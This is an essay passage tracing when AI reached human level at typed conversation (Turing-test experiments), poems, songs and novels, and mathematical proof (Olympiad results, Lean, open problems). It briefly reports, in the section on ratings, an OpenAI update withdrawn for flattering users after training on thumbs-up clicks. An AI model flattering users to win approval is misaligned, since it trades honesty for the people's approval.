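| Ordinary service | 2020 in Phoenix suburbs; 14 cities by September 2026 |
| Data availability | 0, then 2 |
| Simulability | 0, then 1 |
| Evaluation clarity | 0, then 1 |
| Embodiment | 1, then 1 |

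Driving's later ratings match or beat those for naming objects in photographs on all four features, yet computers managed driving eight years later. A program that mislabels one photograph in thirty is as accurate as a person, but a car that failed that often could not complete even a short trip. None of the four features measures how reliable a machine must be at a task.

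## Conversation

Computers matched people at driving on city streets in 2023 but at typed conversation only in 2025, even though a bad reply in a chat does far less harm than a mistake at the wheel. The claim that machines would never converse as people do is by far the oldest in the nine cases. In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes imagined a machine built to look like a person. He wrote that it might utter words, and even cry out when someone touched it in a particular spot, but that it could never arrange words in enough different ways to respond to the meaning of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can.

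Descartes argued that reason is a universal instrument, useful on any occasion, while a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each thing it does. He concluded that no machine could in practice have enough parts for all the occasions of life, but he did not claim that a talking machine was impossible in principle.

### Turing's test and his forecast

Digital computers removed the need to build new parts for each occasion. Turing (1950) explained in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that one computer with enough memory and a suitable program can do the work of any other, though somebody still has to produce the program.

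Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

He also forecast that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the remaining 30%, which people often treat as the pass mark, was part of this forecast and not of the test. The forecast was about 25 years too early.

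Turing answered an argument that economists later made about driving, that nobody can write rules for every situation. His example was what a driver should do if red and green traffic lights came on together. He agreed that the rules could never be complete, but replied that people's behavior might still follow undiscovered natural laws. He also doubted that anyone should write the program by hand. At his own pace of a thousand digits a day, about sixty programmers would need fifty years, so he suggested building a simple program, like a child's mind, and teaching it.

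Turing was right about the method but greatly underestimated the storage it would need. He thought a billion bits would be enough. Llama 3.1, one of the models that later passed his test, has 405 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up about 6,500 times as much storage as he estimated.

### Sentences that seemed to need common sense

The modern version of Descartes's claim is that conversation depends on everyday knowledge that nobody can write down, as Bar-Hillel had argued about translation. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of that knowledge, the Winograd Schema Challenge. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained this example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." In that sentence "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators.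 *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened to the test.

The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader apparently needs to know why a council might refuse a permit. Levesque's conditions excluded pairs that simple word associations could settle. The test also used one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a program that always picked the nearest noun would be right half the time, while people get about 95% right.

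Researchers held the contest once, in 2016. Six programs attempted 60 similar pronoun problems, mostly from published writing, and the best scored 58%. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences by further training a language model on pronoun questions. That November another team reached 90.1%.

Douglas Hofstadter, who had been wrong about what chess required, was more cautious this time. In 2011 he warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Kocijan and colleagues say he was right. A simple word pattern is enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences, and scores fell significantly when other researchers corrected flaws in the questions, training and marking. But Hofstadter expected tricks that worked only on this kind of puzzle. The models that solved these puzzles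 had learned mainly from ordinary text, and the same approach soon worked for conversation.

### How a large language model is made

A large language model starts by learning to predict the next word. In training, it receives a passage up to some point and gives a probability to every word that might come next. As with recorded traffic, the passage contains the right answer.

Suppose the passage reads "The council refused the permit because it feared", and the next word is "violence". If the model gives "violence" a probability of 20%, its penalty is −ln(0.20), or about 1.6. The program adjusts the weights by backpropagation, as it would in a network that labels photographs. If the adjustment raises the probability to 40%, the penalty falls to about 0.9. Over trillions of words, the model can reduce the penalty by learning anything that makes the next word easier to guess, including grammar,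 facts and the reasons councils refuse permits.

A model trained only in this way continues text, which is different from answering. It may follow a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Developers therefore train it on sample conversations written by people, and then on human preferences:

1. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a person picks the better one.
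2. A second network learns to give each reply a score that predicts those choices. If the scores are a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first reply is 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))). Scores of 3 and 1 give 88%, and equal scores give 50%.
3. Further training shifts the first model towards replies that score well. It also penalizes the model for moving too far from its earlier way of writing, because otherwise it tends to find strange replies that the second network overrates.

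The last stage matters a lot for conversation. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred replies from a model with 1.3 billion weights that was trained on human preferences to replies from its ordinary model, which had 175 billion weights.

### One system, many tasks

Text on the internet includes questions followed by answers, titles followed by essays, and English sentences followed by French ones. To predict the next word in all of these, a model has to learn something about answering questions, writing essays and translating. A user can then ask for any of these in plain words. Deep Blue, by contrast, could only play chess, and someone had to build a new program for each new game.

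Computers therefore became able to do many language tasks at nearly the same time. Researchers had put together one set of nine tests and another of eight, covering paraphrasing, question answering, grammar and reasoning about causes, among other things. By September 2022, according to *Beyond rating scales*, twenty models had beaten the human scores, although those came from people with no special expertise. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, and its users could chat, translate a letter and get an essay written in the same window.

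The cases after 2020 are not independent of one another, mainly because translation, conversation, creative writing and mathematical proof all depend on the same kind of model, so one advance improved all four. These four tasks form six of the 36 pairs, and a predictor that puts them all after chess has been right about only one event. Driving is the exception among the late cases, because its progress came largely from recordings of traffic.

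The shared model also makes data availability a less useful measure, because a language model learns much of what it needs for conversation from books and web pages that contain no conversation.

### The three-party test

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported the first experiment in which a machine passed the Turing test in roughly its original form. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), they recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each judge chatted by text with a person and a machine at once on a split screen, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. Judges who guessed would pick the machine as the person half the time, so a machine passes if judges pick it about 50% of the time or more.

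Some models received only some background about the game and a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also got a persona, which told them to write like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, was there to check that judges were paying attention. The second column comes from a later experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute chats.

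| Machine | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human, rather than the real person, nearly three times out of four. Judges who were students at the same university as their human partner were slightly better at spotting machines, but they still picked GPT-4.5 69% of the time.

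Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the 30% of the time that Turing had forecast for about 2000. That threshold is low, since ELIZA reached 27% among the paid online participants.

Judges still did no better than chance against GPT-5 or Llama in fifteen-minute chats, which counters the objection that five minutes is too short. Those chats contained 22 messages, compared with eight in the typical five-minute chat. Length also made no significant difference in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), where readers picked out real group discussions 61% of the time.

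The objection about the persona is more serious, because the same models mostly failed without it. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind. That is true, but these instructions included a person's good guess about what judges would find human. The people in the game got no such coaching, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that these people might have done as well as the machine if told to play a slangy nineteen-year-old. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that models could appear humanlike but might be less able to work out what that takes.

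### Longer games and tougher judges

A Finnish experiment has since answered much of Bergen's point. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own prompt. They expected it to fail, because there is much less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday Finnish differs considerably from written Finnish. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human and three were undecided.

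Many judges took casual spelling and slang as signs of a person, and judgments based on language were wrong more often than right. Judgments based on the models' known weaknesses were more accurate.

The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes rather than fifteen, but judges asked only about five questions each and spent part of the time answering someone else's questions. With so few judges, the outcome is also consistent with a true success rate of about two in three. The result is decent evidence that a model can write its own persona, but weak evidence about long conversations.

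Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, the closest to a trial with expert judges. The model got the slang and the facts right, but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Jones and Bergen list versions of the test still to try, including ones with AI experts, psychologists or people with money at stake as judges, and ones with chats of an hour or more.

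Speech is harder for machines to fake than text, and Turing deliberately excluded voices from his game. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people correctly classified 84% of spoken conversations between a person and a machine, but misjudged about 30% of those between two people.

The best-known bet on the subject sets a higher standard than any of these experiments. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 going to the winner's chosen charity. In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) stressed that the judges would have only text to go on. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) explains the rules, which give each judge two hours with each candidate. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil did not claim the money when supporters of the chatbot Eugene Goostman announced in 2014 that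 it had passed the Turing test.

Kurzweil's bet was still open in autumn 2025. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave him an 85% chance of winning, in response to the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). Their median estimate for when an AI would pass a long test, with informed judges trying hard to catch it, was May 2029.

### Ratings instead of a score

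Unlike a finished game of Go, a conversation has no exact score, and two good replies to the same message may not share a single word. Developers got around this by turning opinions into numbers, such as the preference scores used in training. Another example is the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models and vote. The site combines the votes much as chess ratings combine the results of games.

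Human ratings were good enough to train on, but they measure what people like. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. The update's training had given weight to their thumbs-up clicks.

The Turing test has a similar weakness, since it depends on what judges expect of people and machines. Some of Jones and Bergen's judges decided ELIZA was human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Judges also took ignorance as a sign of humanity, and verdicts based on a partner's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Turing's sample questions included a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet.

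### Task record

Computers reached skilled-human level in 2025 in typed chats of up to fifteen minutes with ordinary judges, based on a direct comparison with people. Someone who insisted on the terms of Kapor's bet, or on speech, would say computers had not reached it yet. Descartes asked only for sensible replies at the level of the dullest person, a standard ChatGPT probably met by 2023.

In Descartes's time there was no machine-readable text, no simulator and no agreed way to score a conversation, so all the ratings for 1637 are 0, as they would be for 1950. By 2024, data availability was 2. Simulability was 1 because a model could practise on a network that imitated human raters, and evaluation clarity was 1 because votes were a usable proxy.

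| | Conversation |
|---|---|
| Claim | Descartes, 1637: no machine could answer the sense of whatever people say to it |
| First demonstration | 1966 (ELIZA) |
| Skilled-human level | 2025 (typed chats of up to fifteen minutes) |
| Ordinary service | about 2023 |
| Data availability | 0, then 2 |
| Simulability | 0, then 1 |
| Evaluation clarity | 0, then 1 |
| Embodiment | 0, then 0 |

These ratings are the same as those for translation, which also reached skilled-human level in 2025. The features predict that the two tasks would reach that level at the same time, which is correct to the nearest year. However, the same model does both tasks, so they were unlikely to reach it far apart.

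## Poems, songs and novels

By 2025, trained writers reading blind preferred short passages by specially trained AI models to passages by other trained writers. In 2026, songs with AI vocals reached the charts in three countries. If a machine needs a clear score to learn a task, poems, songs and novels should have been among the last things AI managed, because two readers may disagree completely about whether a poem is any good, even though they will usually agree that a translation has dropped a sentence.

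### Originality and feeling

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In a less often quoted note, she suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could put the rules of harmony into a form it could use. So she accepted that a machine might produce music, but not that it could originate anything in that music.

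In *The mind of mechanical man*, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson (1949) would not accept that a machine equals a brain until one could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. He did not count work produced by "the chance fall of symbols".

Jefferson demanded both that a machine write a sonnet and that it feel something in doing so. Anyone can test the first, but readers cannot tell from a sonnet whether its author felt anything. People write touching verses for greeting cards without feeling much, and a grieving person may write a bad poem. Turing replied in 1950 that, on the strictest reading, the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same goes for other people. He suggested questioning the author instead, for example about whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day"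 in Shakespeare's line. Chatbots now answer such questions fluently, but their answers are also text and leave the doubt about feeling unresolved, so only the ability to produce the work can be dated.

Lovelace's claim is harder to place. *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, notes of an October 1949 seminar, records the mathematician Max Newman saying that logic could not settle whether minds are machines. He thought the question rested on a belief that machines could do nothing radically new, and that people should investigate this belief by experiment.

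Jefferson's phrase about chance describes one step in how a language model writes. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a poem has reached "the moon hung over the harbor like a", and the model gives "lantern" 80%, "coin" 15% and "tooth" 5%. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 0.5, the program writes "lantern" 96% of the time. At T = 2, it writes "lantern" 59% of the time, and "tooth" rises to 15%. Low settings tend to produce clichés, and very high ones produce nonsense. Chance only picks among the options, whose probabilities come from training on what people have written.

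### Readers who could not tell

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, of the University of Pittsburgh, showed 1,634 people ten poems each. Five were by a well-known poet, such as Shakespeare or Sylvia Plath, and five were by an early version of ChatGPT imitating that poet. The readers correctly judged whether a poem was by a person or a machine 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

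A second group of 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. According to a press release from Nature Asia, readers who didn't know who had written the poems rated the AI ones higher. Readers who believed that AI had written a poem rated it lower on 13 of the 14 qualities, regardless of who wrote it. Porter and Machery suggested that people liked the AI poems better because they were easier to understand, and assumed that the poems they liked were written by humans.

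Ernest Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, had a much lower opinion of the poems. Both sides could be right, because most readers in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year at most. The experiment shows that AI verse can pass for human among people who rarely read verse, which is a fairly easy test.

### Trained writers as judges

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) set a higher standard. The researchers paid 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programs $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Three AI models, including GPT-4o, got the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages. In a second round, the researchers trained 30 separate copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of one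 living author.

The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The first-round percentages are calculated from the odds ratios in the paper.

| Share choosing the AI passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, AI with instructions only | 27% | 57% |
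| Better written, AI trained on the author | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, AI with instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, AI trained on the author | 74% | 80% |

When the AI was given only instructions, experts strongly preferred the human writing, while other readers preferred the AI's. After the AI was trained on a single author's work, the experts preferred its writing. The researchers attributed part of the experts' earlier dislike to clichés, which the training reduced. How much an author had written made little difference.

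This is the best evidence that AI can write as well as skilled people, but it covers very short work. The second round used only 30 AI passages. The human writers were imitating another author, which may not be what they do best, and they worked from 20 samples, while the AI had trained on everything that author had published.

The study also measured how much readers agreed with one another, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. In the first round, agreement on the quality of the writing was 0.41 among the trained writers and 0.08 among the general readers. The study cites a similar blind quiz run by The New York Times, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

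### Songs on the charts

AI songs have reached several charts, with very different amounts of human work behind them.

| Song | Chart and highest place | AI's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk My Walk" | Billboard Country Digital Song Sales, no. 1 (2025) | the recording, under a virtual artist's name | unclear |
| A version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" | Australian singles, no. 2 (May 2026) | vocals and drums | the original song, and production |
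| "Rubberz" | Billboard Hot 100, no. 58 (summer 2026) | apparently nearly everything | disputed |
| "The Adult I Dreamed Of" | Melon Top 100, South Korea, no. 1 (November 2026) | vocals | lyrics, planning and editing |

The first of these is the least significant, because a song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on that country chart, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026).

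"Rubberz" is the closest thing to a hit made by a machine alone. The American rapper Fenix Flexin released it in June 2026 and denied that AI had made it. The producer Medasin then showed that the program Treblo could easily reproduce its vocal style, and that one early snippet had Treblo's former name, Sonauto, in its filename. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) reports that Treblo's own detection tool rated the track "Very likely Treblo", and that one of the company's founders said someone appeared to have used its model. By August, the song had more than 35 million plays on Spotify, according to 凤凰网's *杀入Billboard，单曲播放量3500万次，4人团队小众App正凭“免费无限”改写AI音乐？* (2026).

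Treblo makes music by removing noise. In training, a program of this kind adds random noise to recordings, and a network learns to remove it. To make a new song, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description. As 凤凰网 explains, a user who dislikes the chorus can select it, and the program replaces that section with noise and rebuilds it to fit the parts on either side. A person can therefore shape a song a good deal by rejecting what doesn't work, without playing or singing. This makes it hard to say how much of "Rubberz" was human work, even if a program produced all the sound.

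The Korean song involved more ordinary songwriting. Its makers, two established producers, used the program Suno for the voice. The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026) reports that they disclosed this in the album description and that the song stayed at number one for more than a week. So the recordings that placed highest on general charts were of songs that people had written, though two songs are too few to make a pattern.

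The charts are also becoming a worse guide to what AI can do. In July 2026 the international body for the recording industry said that a track must be "substantially human made" to qualify for official charts. Australia then barred wholly AI-generated tracks from the end of August, and now requires that people wrote the song and performed the lead vocal and main instruments, according to an Associated Press story on Rock 102, *Australia’s music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (2026). Under that rule the Madonna cover would not qualify. An opinion article on Hypebot, *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), criticizes the new chart rules for catching AI recordings but ignoring AI help with the writing. A chatbot-written song sung by a person would be very hard to detect.

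### Novels for sale

The 2016 survey of AI researchers included a Top 40 song and a bestselling book among its milestones. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. In 20% of them, the detector flagged more than a quarter of the text. Those books made 12.1% of early sales, and by spring 2026 their share of all sales in the sample had reached about 20%. The most successful sold 80,431 copies and took in $643,000. None of the books disclosed whether AI had helped to write them.

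These books still sold fewer copies on average and made up only 10% of the top-selling 5% of books. The true numbers may be higher, since the same detector missed 97% of the passages by author-trained models in the 2025 study. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), detector accuracy also varies sharply with how the text was produced.

A detector cannot show who planned the plot or revised the draft, but one author has described her process. Wilkins (2026), in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year*, reports that Coral Hart has published about 370 romance novels since February 2025, or about four a week. She uses ChatGPT for dialogue and xAI's Grok for sex scenes, and says she can now draft a whole book in one sequence. That pace leaves little time for editing. She reportedly sold about 50,000 copies of more than 200 novels in one year,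 or roughly 250 copies each.

Established publishers and prize juries have mostly tried to keep such books out. In March 2026 Hachette canceled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after a detector flagged about 78% of it (*StoryScope*, 2026). In September the jury of the Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, dropped a novel by Thélyson Orélien from its longlist over suspected AI use. Orélien denies using AI but admits "mistakes" involving plagiarism (Rivet, *Top-selling novelist denies AI use, admits plagiarism 'mistakes'*, 2026). The eventual winner, Philippe Jaenada, said on French radio that he had used ChatGPT three times while writing his book (Entangled Text, *Prix Goncourt winner Philippe Jaenada admits he used*, 2026).

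### Learning without a score

Two of the four features suggested that AI would do creative work early, because examples are plentiful and the work needs no body. The other two suggested the opposite, because poetry, unlike Go, has no rules that settle whether an attempt succeeded, and readers barely agree. Without such rules a program cannot practise alone, and a network that imitates readers is a poor substitute when they disagree so much. Frey and Osborne had also named creativity as one of the main obstacles to automation.

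AI could learn to write books and songs without a clear score for quality because its training has an exact target, the next word of a real book or the clean version of a real recording, so nobody has to judge the book or the song. Creative work is therefore a counterexample to the view that a machine cannot learn a task without a clear score for it. A score may still matter for surpassing people. Go has a clear winner, and self-play took AI far beyond the best human players. Nothing comparable has happened in fiction, where models have mainly had human books to imitate.

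A sceptic can reply that AI has succeeded only where the standard is low. A poem by AI can easily pass as human when the judges seldom read poetry, and a hit song only has to please people for a few weeks. Nobody has shown that AI can write a novel people will still read in fifty years.

Some of the evidence supports this. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues measured how much of each book consisted of rare phrases that already existed in other books. They counted a phrase as rare if it had five or more words and appeared in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a vast sample of the internet. Such phrases made up 41.6% of bestsellers with substantial AI text and 19.1% of fiction that had won or been nominated for major prizes. This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring Lovelace's complaint. But the figure for self-published bestsellers with no detected AI text was 37.2%,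 so most of the gap is between popular and prize-winning fiction, and AI and human authors of popular fiction differ little. *StoryScope* found that AI stories also differ from human ones in their narrative choices, even without the telltale wording.

The standard in that reply is still too high. The trained writers in the 2025 experiment judged which passage was better, which is a harder test than passing as human. Very few professional novelists write a lasting book, so doing so is a test of greatness rather than skill. No AI novel could have met that standard by 2026 anyway, because it takes decades to see whether a book lasts. Prizes are a quicker test, and Prospect's *Tell Me Why... AI has killed the author* refers to literary prizes going to stories it describes as apparently AI-generated.

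The sceptic has a point about the score, however. AI has done well where people's judgments come quickly, through blind comparisons, sales or play counts, and its standing is least certain where those judgments take longest. So a clear score may help a good deal without being necessary.

### Task record

AI reached skilled-human level in 2025 for short prose, the only kind of writing for which trained writers, judging blind, favored AI. It reached that level for popular songs in 2026, if a voice or a recording is enough to count. There is no good evidence that it has done so for whole novels of literary quality. The first demonstration was the *Illiac Suite*, a string quartet that a computer at the University of Illinois composed in 1957.

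Simulability and evaluation clarity both stay at 0 because readers disagree so much. A more generous judge could give each a 1, as for conversation, because developers train models on people's preferences. Creative work would then have the same ratings as translation and conversation. The current ratings place it after both, but all three arrived in the same year.

| | Poems, songs and novels |
|---|---|
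| Claim | Lovelace, 1843: the engine cannot originate anything; Jefferson, 1949: no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet from felt emotion |
| First demonstration | 1957 |
| Skilled-human level | 2025 (short prose) |
| Ordinary service | by 2025 (self-published novels) |
| Data availability | 0, then 2 |
| Simulability | 0, then 0 |
| Evaluation clarity | 0, then 0 |
| Embodiment | 0, then 0 |

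## Mathematical proof

Software can determine whether a proof is correct, while readers may never agree on whether a poem is good. AI reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics contest in 2025, the year trained writers preferred its short prose. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose had argued since 1989 that no computer can have mathematical insight.

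### Penrose's argument

Penrose set out the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a more careful version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. If a machine could apply a set of axioms and rules, and that set covers ordinary arithmetic and never contradicts itself, then some true statement about whole numbers has no proof in it. Gödel showed how to construct such a statement. Penrose claimed that mathematicians can still see that the statement is true, and that their insight therefore cannot consist of following such rules.

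The 1994 book puts this in terms of programs that never stop, the subject of Turing's 1936 proof. Suppose every program that takes a whole number as input has its own number.

1. Let A be a program that contains every method mathematicians have for showing that a computation never stops. Given two numbers p and n, A halts only if program p, started on n, runs forever.
2. Give A the same number twice. A(n, n) halts only if program n, started on n, runs forever.
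3. A(n, n) depends on just one number, so it is itself one of the numbered programs. Call it program k.
4. Set n to k. A(k, k) halts only if program k, started on k, runs forever. But program k started on k is A(k, k). If it halted, it would also run forever, which is impossible, so it runs forever.
5. A can therefore never establish this fact, yet we have just worked it out. So A does not contain every method mathematicians have.

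The usual reply is that the argument works only if A is never wrong. People and programs can both prove that if A is never wrong, then A(k, k) runs forever. To drop the assumption, mathematicians would have to know that their own methods never lead to a false result, and they don't. The logician Gottlob Frege trusted his axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. In a review of the 1994 book, the philosopher Hilary Putnam added that a program matching a mathematician's abilities might be too long for anyone to understand, let alone prove sound.

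Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they accept after careful reflection. He also drew a more guarded conclusion in 1994, that mathematicians do not rely on any algorithm they could know to be sound. That is probably right, but they could still be running an algorithm whose soundness they can't know.

### What it predicted about theorems

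Strictly, the argument gave little basis for predictions. If a theorem has a proof from the standard axioms, a program can find it by writing out every string of symbols, shortest first, and checking each one. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out this method, but the method is useless in practice. With 100 symbols to choose from, finding a proof 1,000 symbols long could take up to about 10²⁰⁰⁰ attempts.

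Machines had been proving theorems for decades. In 1956 a program by Newell, Simon and Shaw proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. In 1996 a program by William McCune searched for about eight days and proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s.

Penrose did draw practical lessons, though. The 1994 book shows a chess position in which a blocked wall of pawns guarantees a draw, but the program Deep Thought captured a rook, which opened the wall, and lost. Penrose took the blunder as a sign that the program had no understanding. A reader could fairly conclude that computers would also struggle with the parts of mathematics that need understanding, but that expectation has held up poorly.

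### Lean, a referee that never tires

Software can check a proof written in Lean, the language introduced earlier, and either accept or reject it. Suppose a user wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The user first writes that if a = 2m and b = 2n, then some whole number k satisfies a + b = 2k. The user then proposes k = m + n. Lean changes the goal to 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), and the user finishes by citing the rule for multiplying out brackets. If the user had proposed k = m, the goal would have become 2m + 2n = 2m, and Lean would have rejected any attempted proof.

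A small program called the kernel makes the final check of a proof, using a few basic rules. The check is the same whether a person, a search program or a language model found the proof, and regardless of how many attempts failed first.

A proof in Lean resembles a game of Go. The position is whatever remains to prove, each step is a move, and the player wins when Lean's kernel accepts the proof. Unlike in Go, the possible moves are unlimited, because someone writing a proof can introduce any intermediate statement. Proof also lacks an opponent, which in Go automatically supplies practice of the right difficulty.

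Google DeepMind's AlphaProof got around the second problem by generating its own training problems. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into tens of millions of Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm because they still produced definite statements to prove or disprove. A network proposed steps, a tree search explored them, and the network then trained on the proofs the kernel accepted. For a hard contest problem, AlphaProof generated many variations and trained on those until it could solve the original.

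In July 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Their 28 points out of 42 would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. DeepMind published its full account in *Nature* in November 2025, according to Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean.

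### Gold without Lean

By the time that account came out, AI had passed silver-medal level, mostly without Lean. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six Olympiad problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42, the gold-medal cutoff. Both models read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in prose within the students' time limits. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

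So the gold medal did not require an exact verdict, though it may have required a weaker one. Developers had trained such models heavily on problems with a single final answer, which a program can mark, and the skill seems to have carried over to full written proofs. Developers can also have a second model mark the proofs. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2 this way and reported in November 2025 that the model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam contest, though the solutions were public by then.

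In December 2025, Axiom produced solutions in Lean to that year's Putnam, decades ahead of the 2016 forecast. No model in 2025 solved the Olympiad's sixth problem, usually the hardest. The forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that several systems scored a perfect 42 a year later.

Contest problems have known answers, and the problem-setters make sure that a clever student can solve one in an afternoon. Nobody knows in advance whether an open problem has a short solution, or even whether the statement in question is true.

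### Open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions, ranging from minor to famous, which became the first large testing ground for AI. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some because people noticed that an old paper had already answered them. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts how an OpenAI model disproved a much better-known Erdős conjecture in May 2026. Erdős had guessed that, among n points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n.

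In August, OpenAI announced results on ten more open problems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten would cost about $2,000 at the prices of its public model. The model found the results without Lean. People then worked with it to write up the arguments, and afterwards it translated them into Lean, which confirmed them.

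The next month OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Lean played a major part in both OpenAI's work and a rival project by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge.

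Then, on 6 October, OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems in a single day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the figures:

| OpenAI's release of October 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Open problems the model attempted | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372 |
| Fully solved | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved only in special cases | another 27% |
| With a complete Lean proof | 42% |
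| Settled by a counterexample | 21% |
| Average computing time per result | about 3 hours |

About 234 of the 4,000 attempts, or roughly 6%, produced full solutions. That is a remarkably high rate for problems that had defeated specialists, but most of the problems remained open. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by 10 October, and fourteen more had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

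One of the papers proves that, if two other new results in the release hold up, no algorithm can decide for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers.

### The Riemann hypothesis

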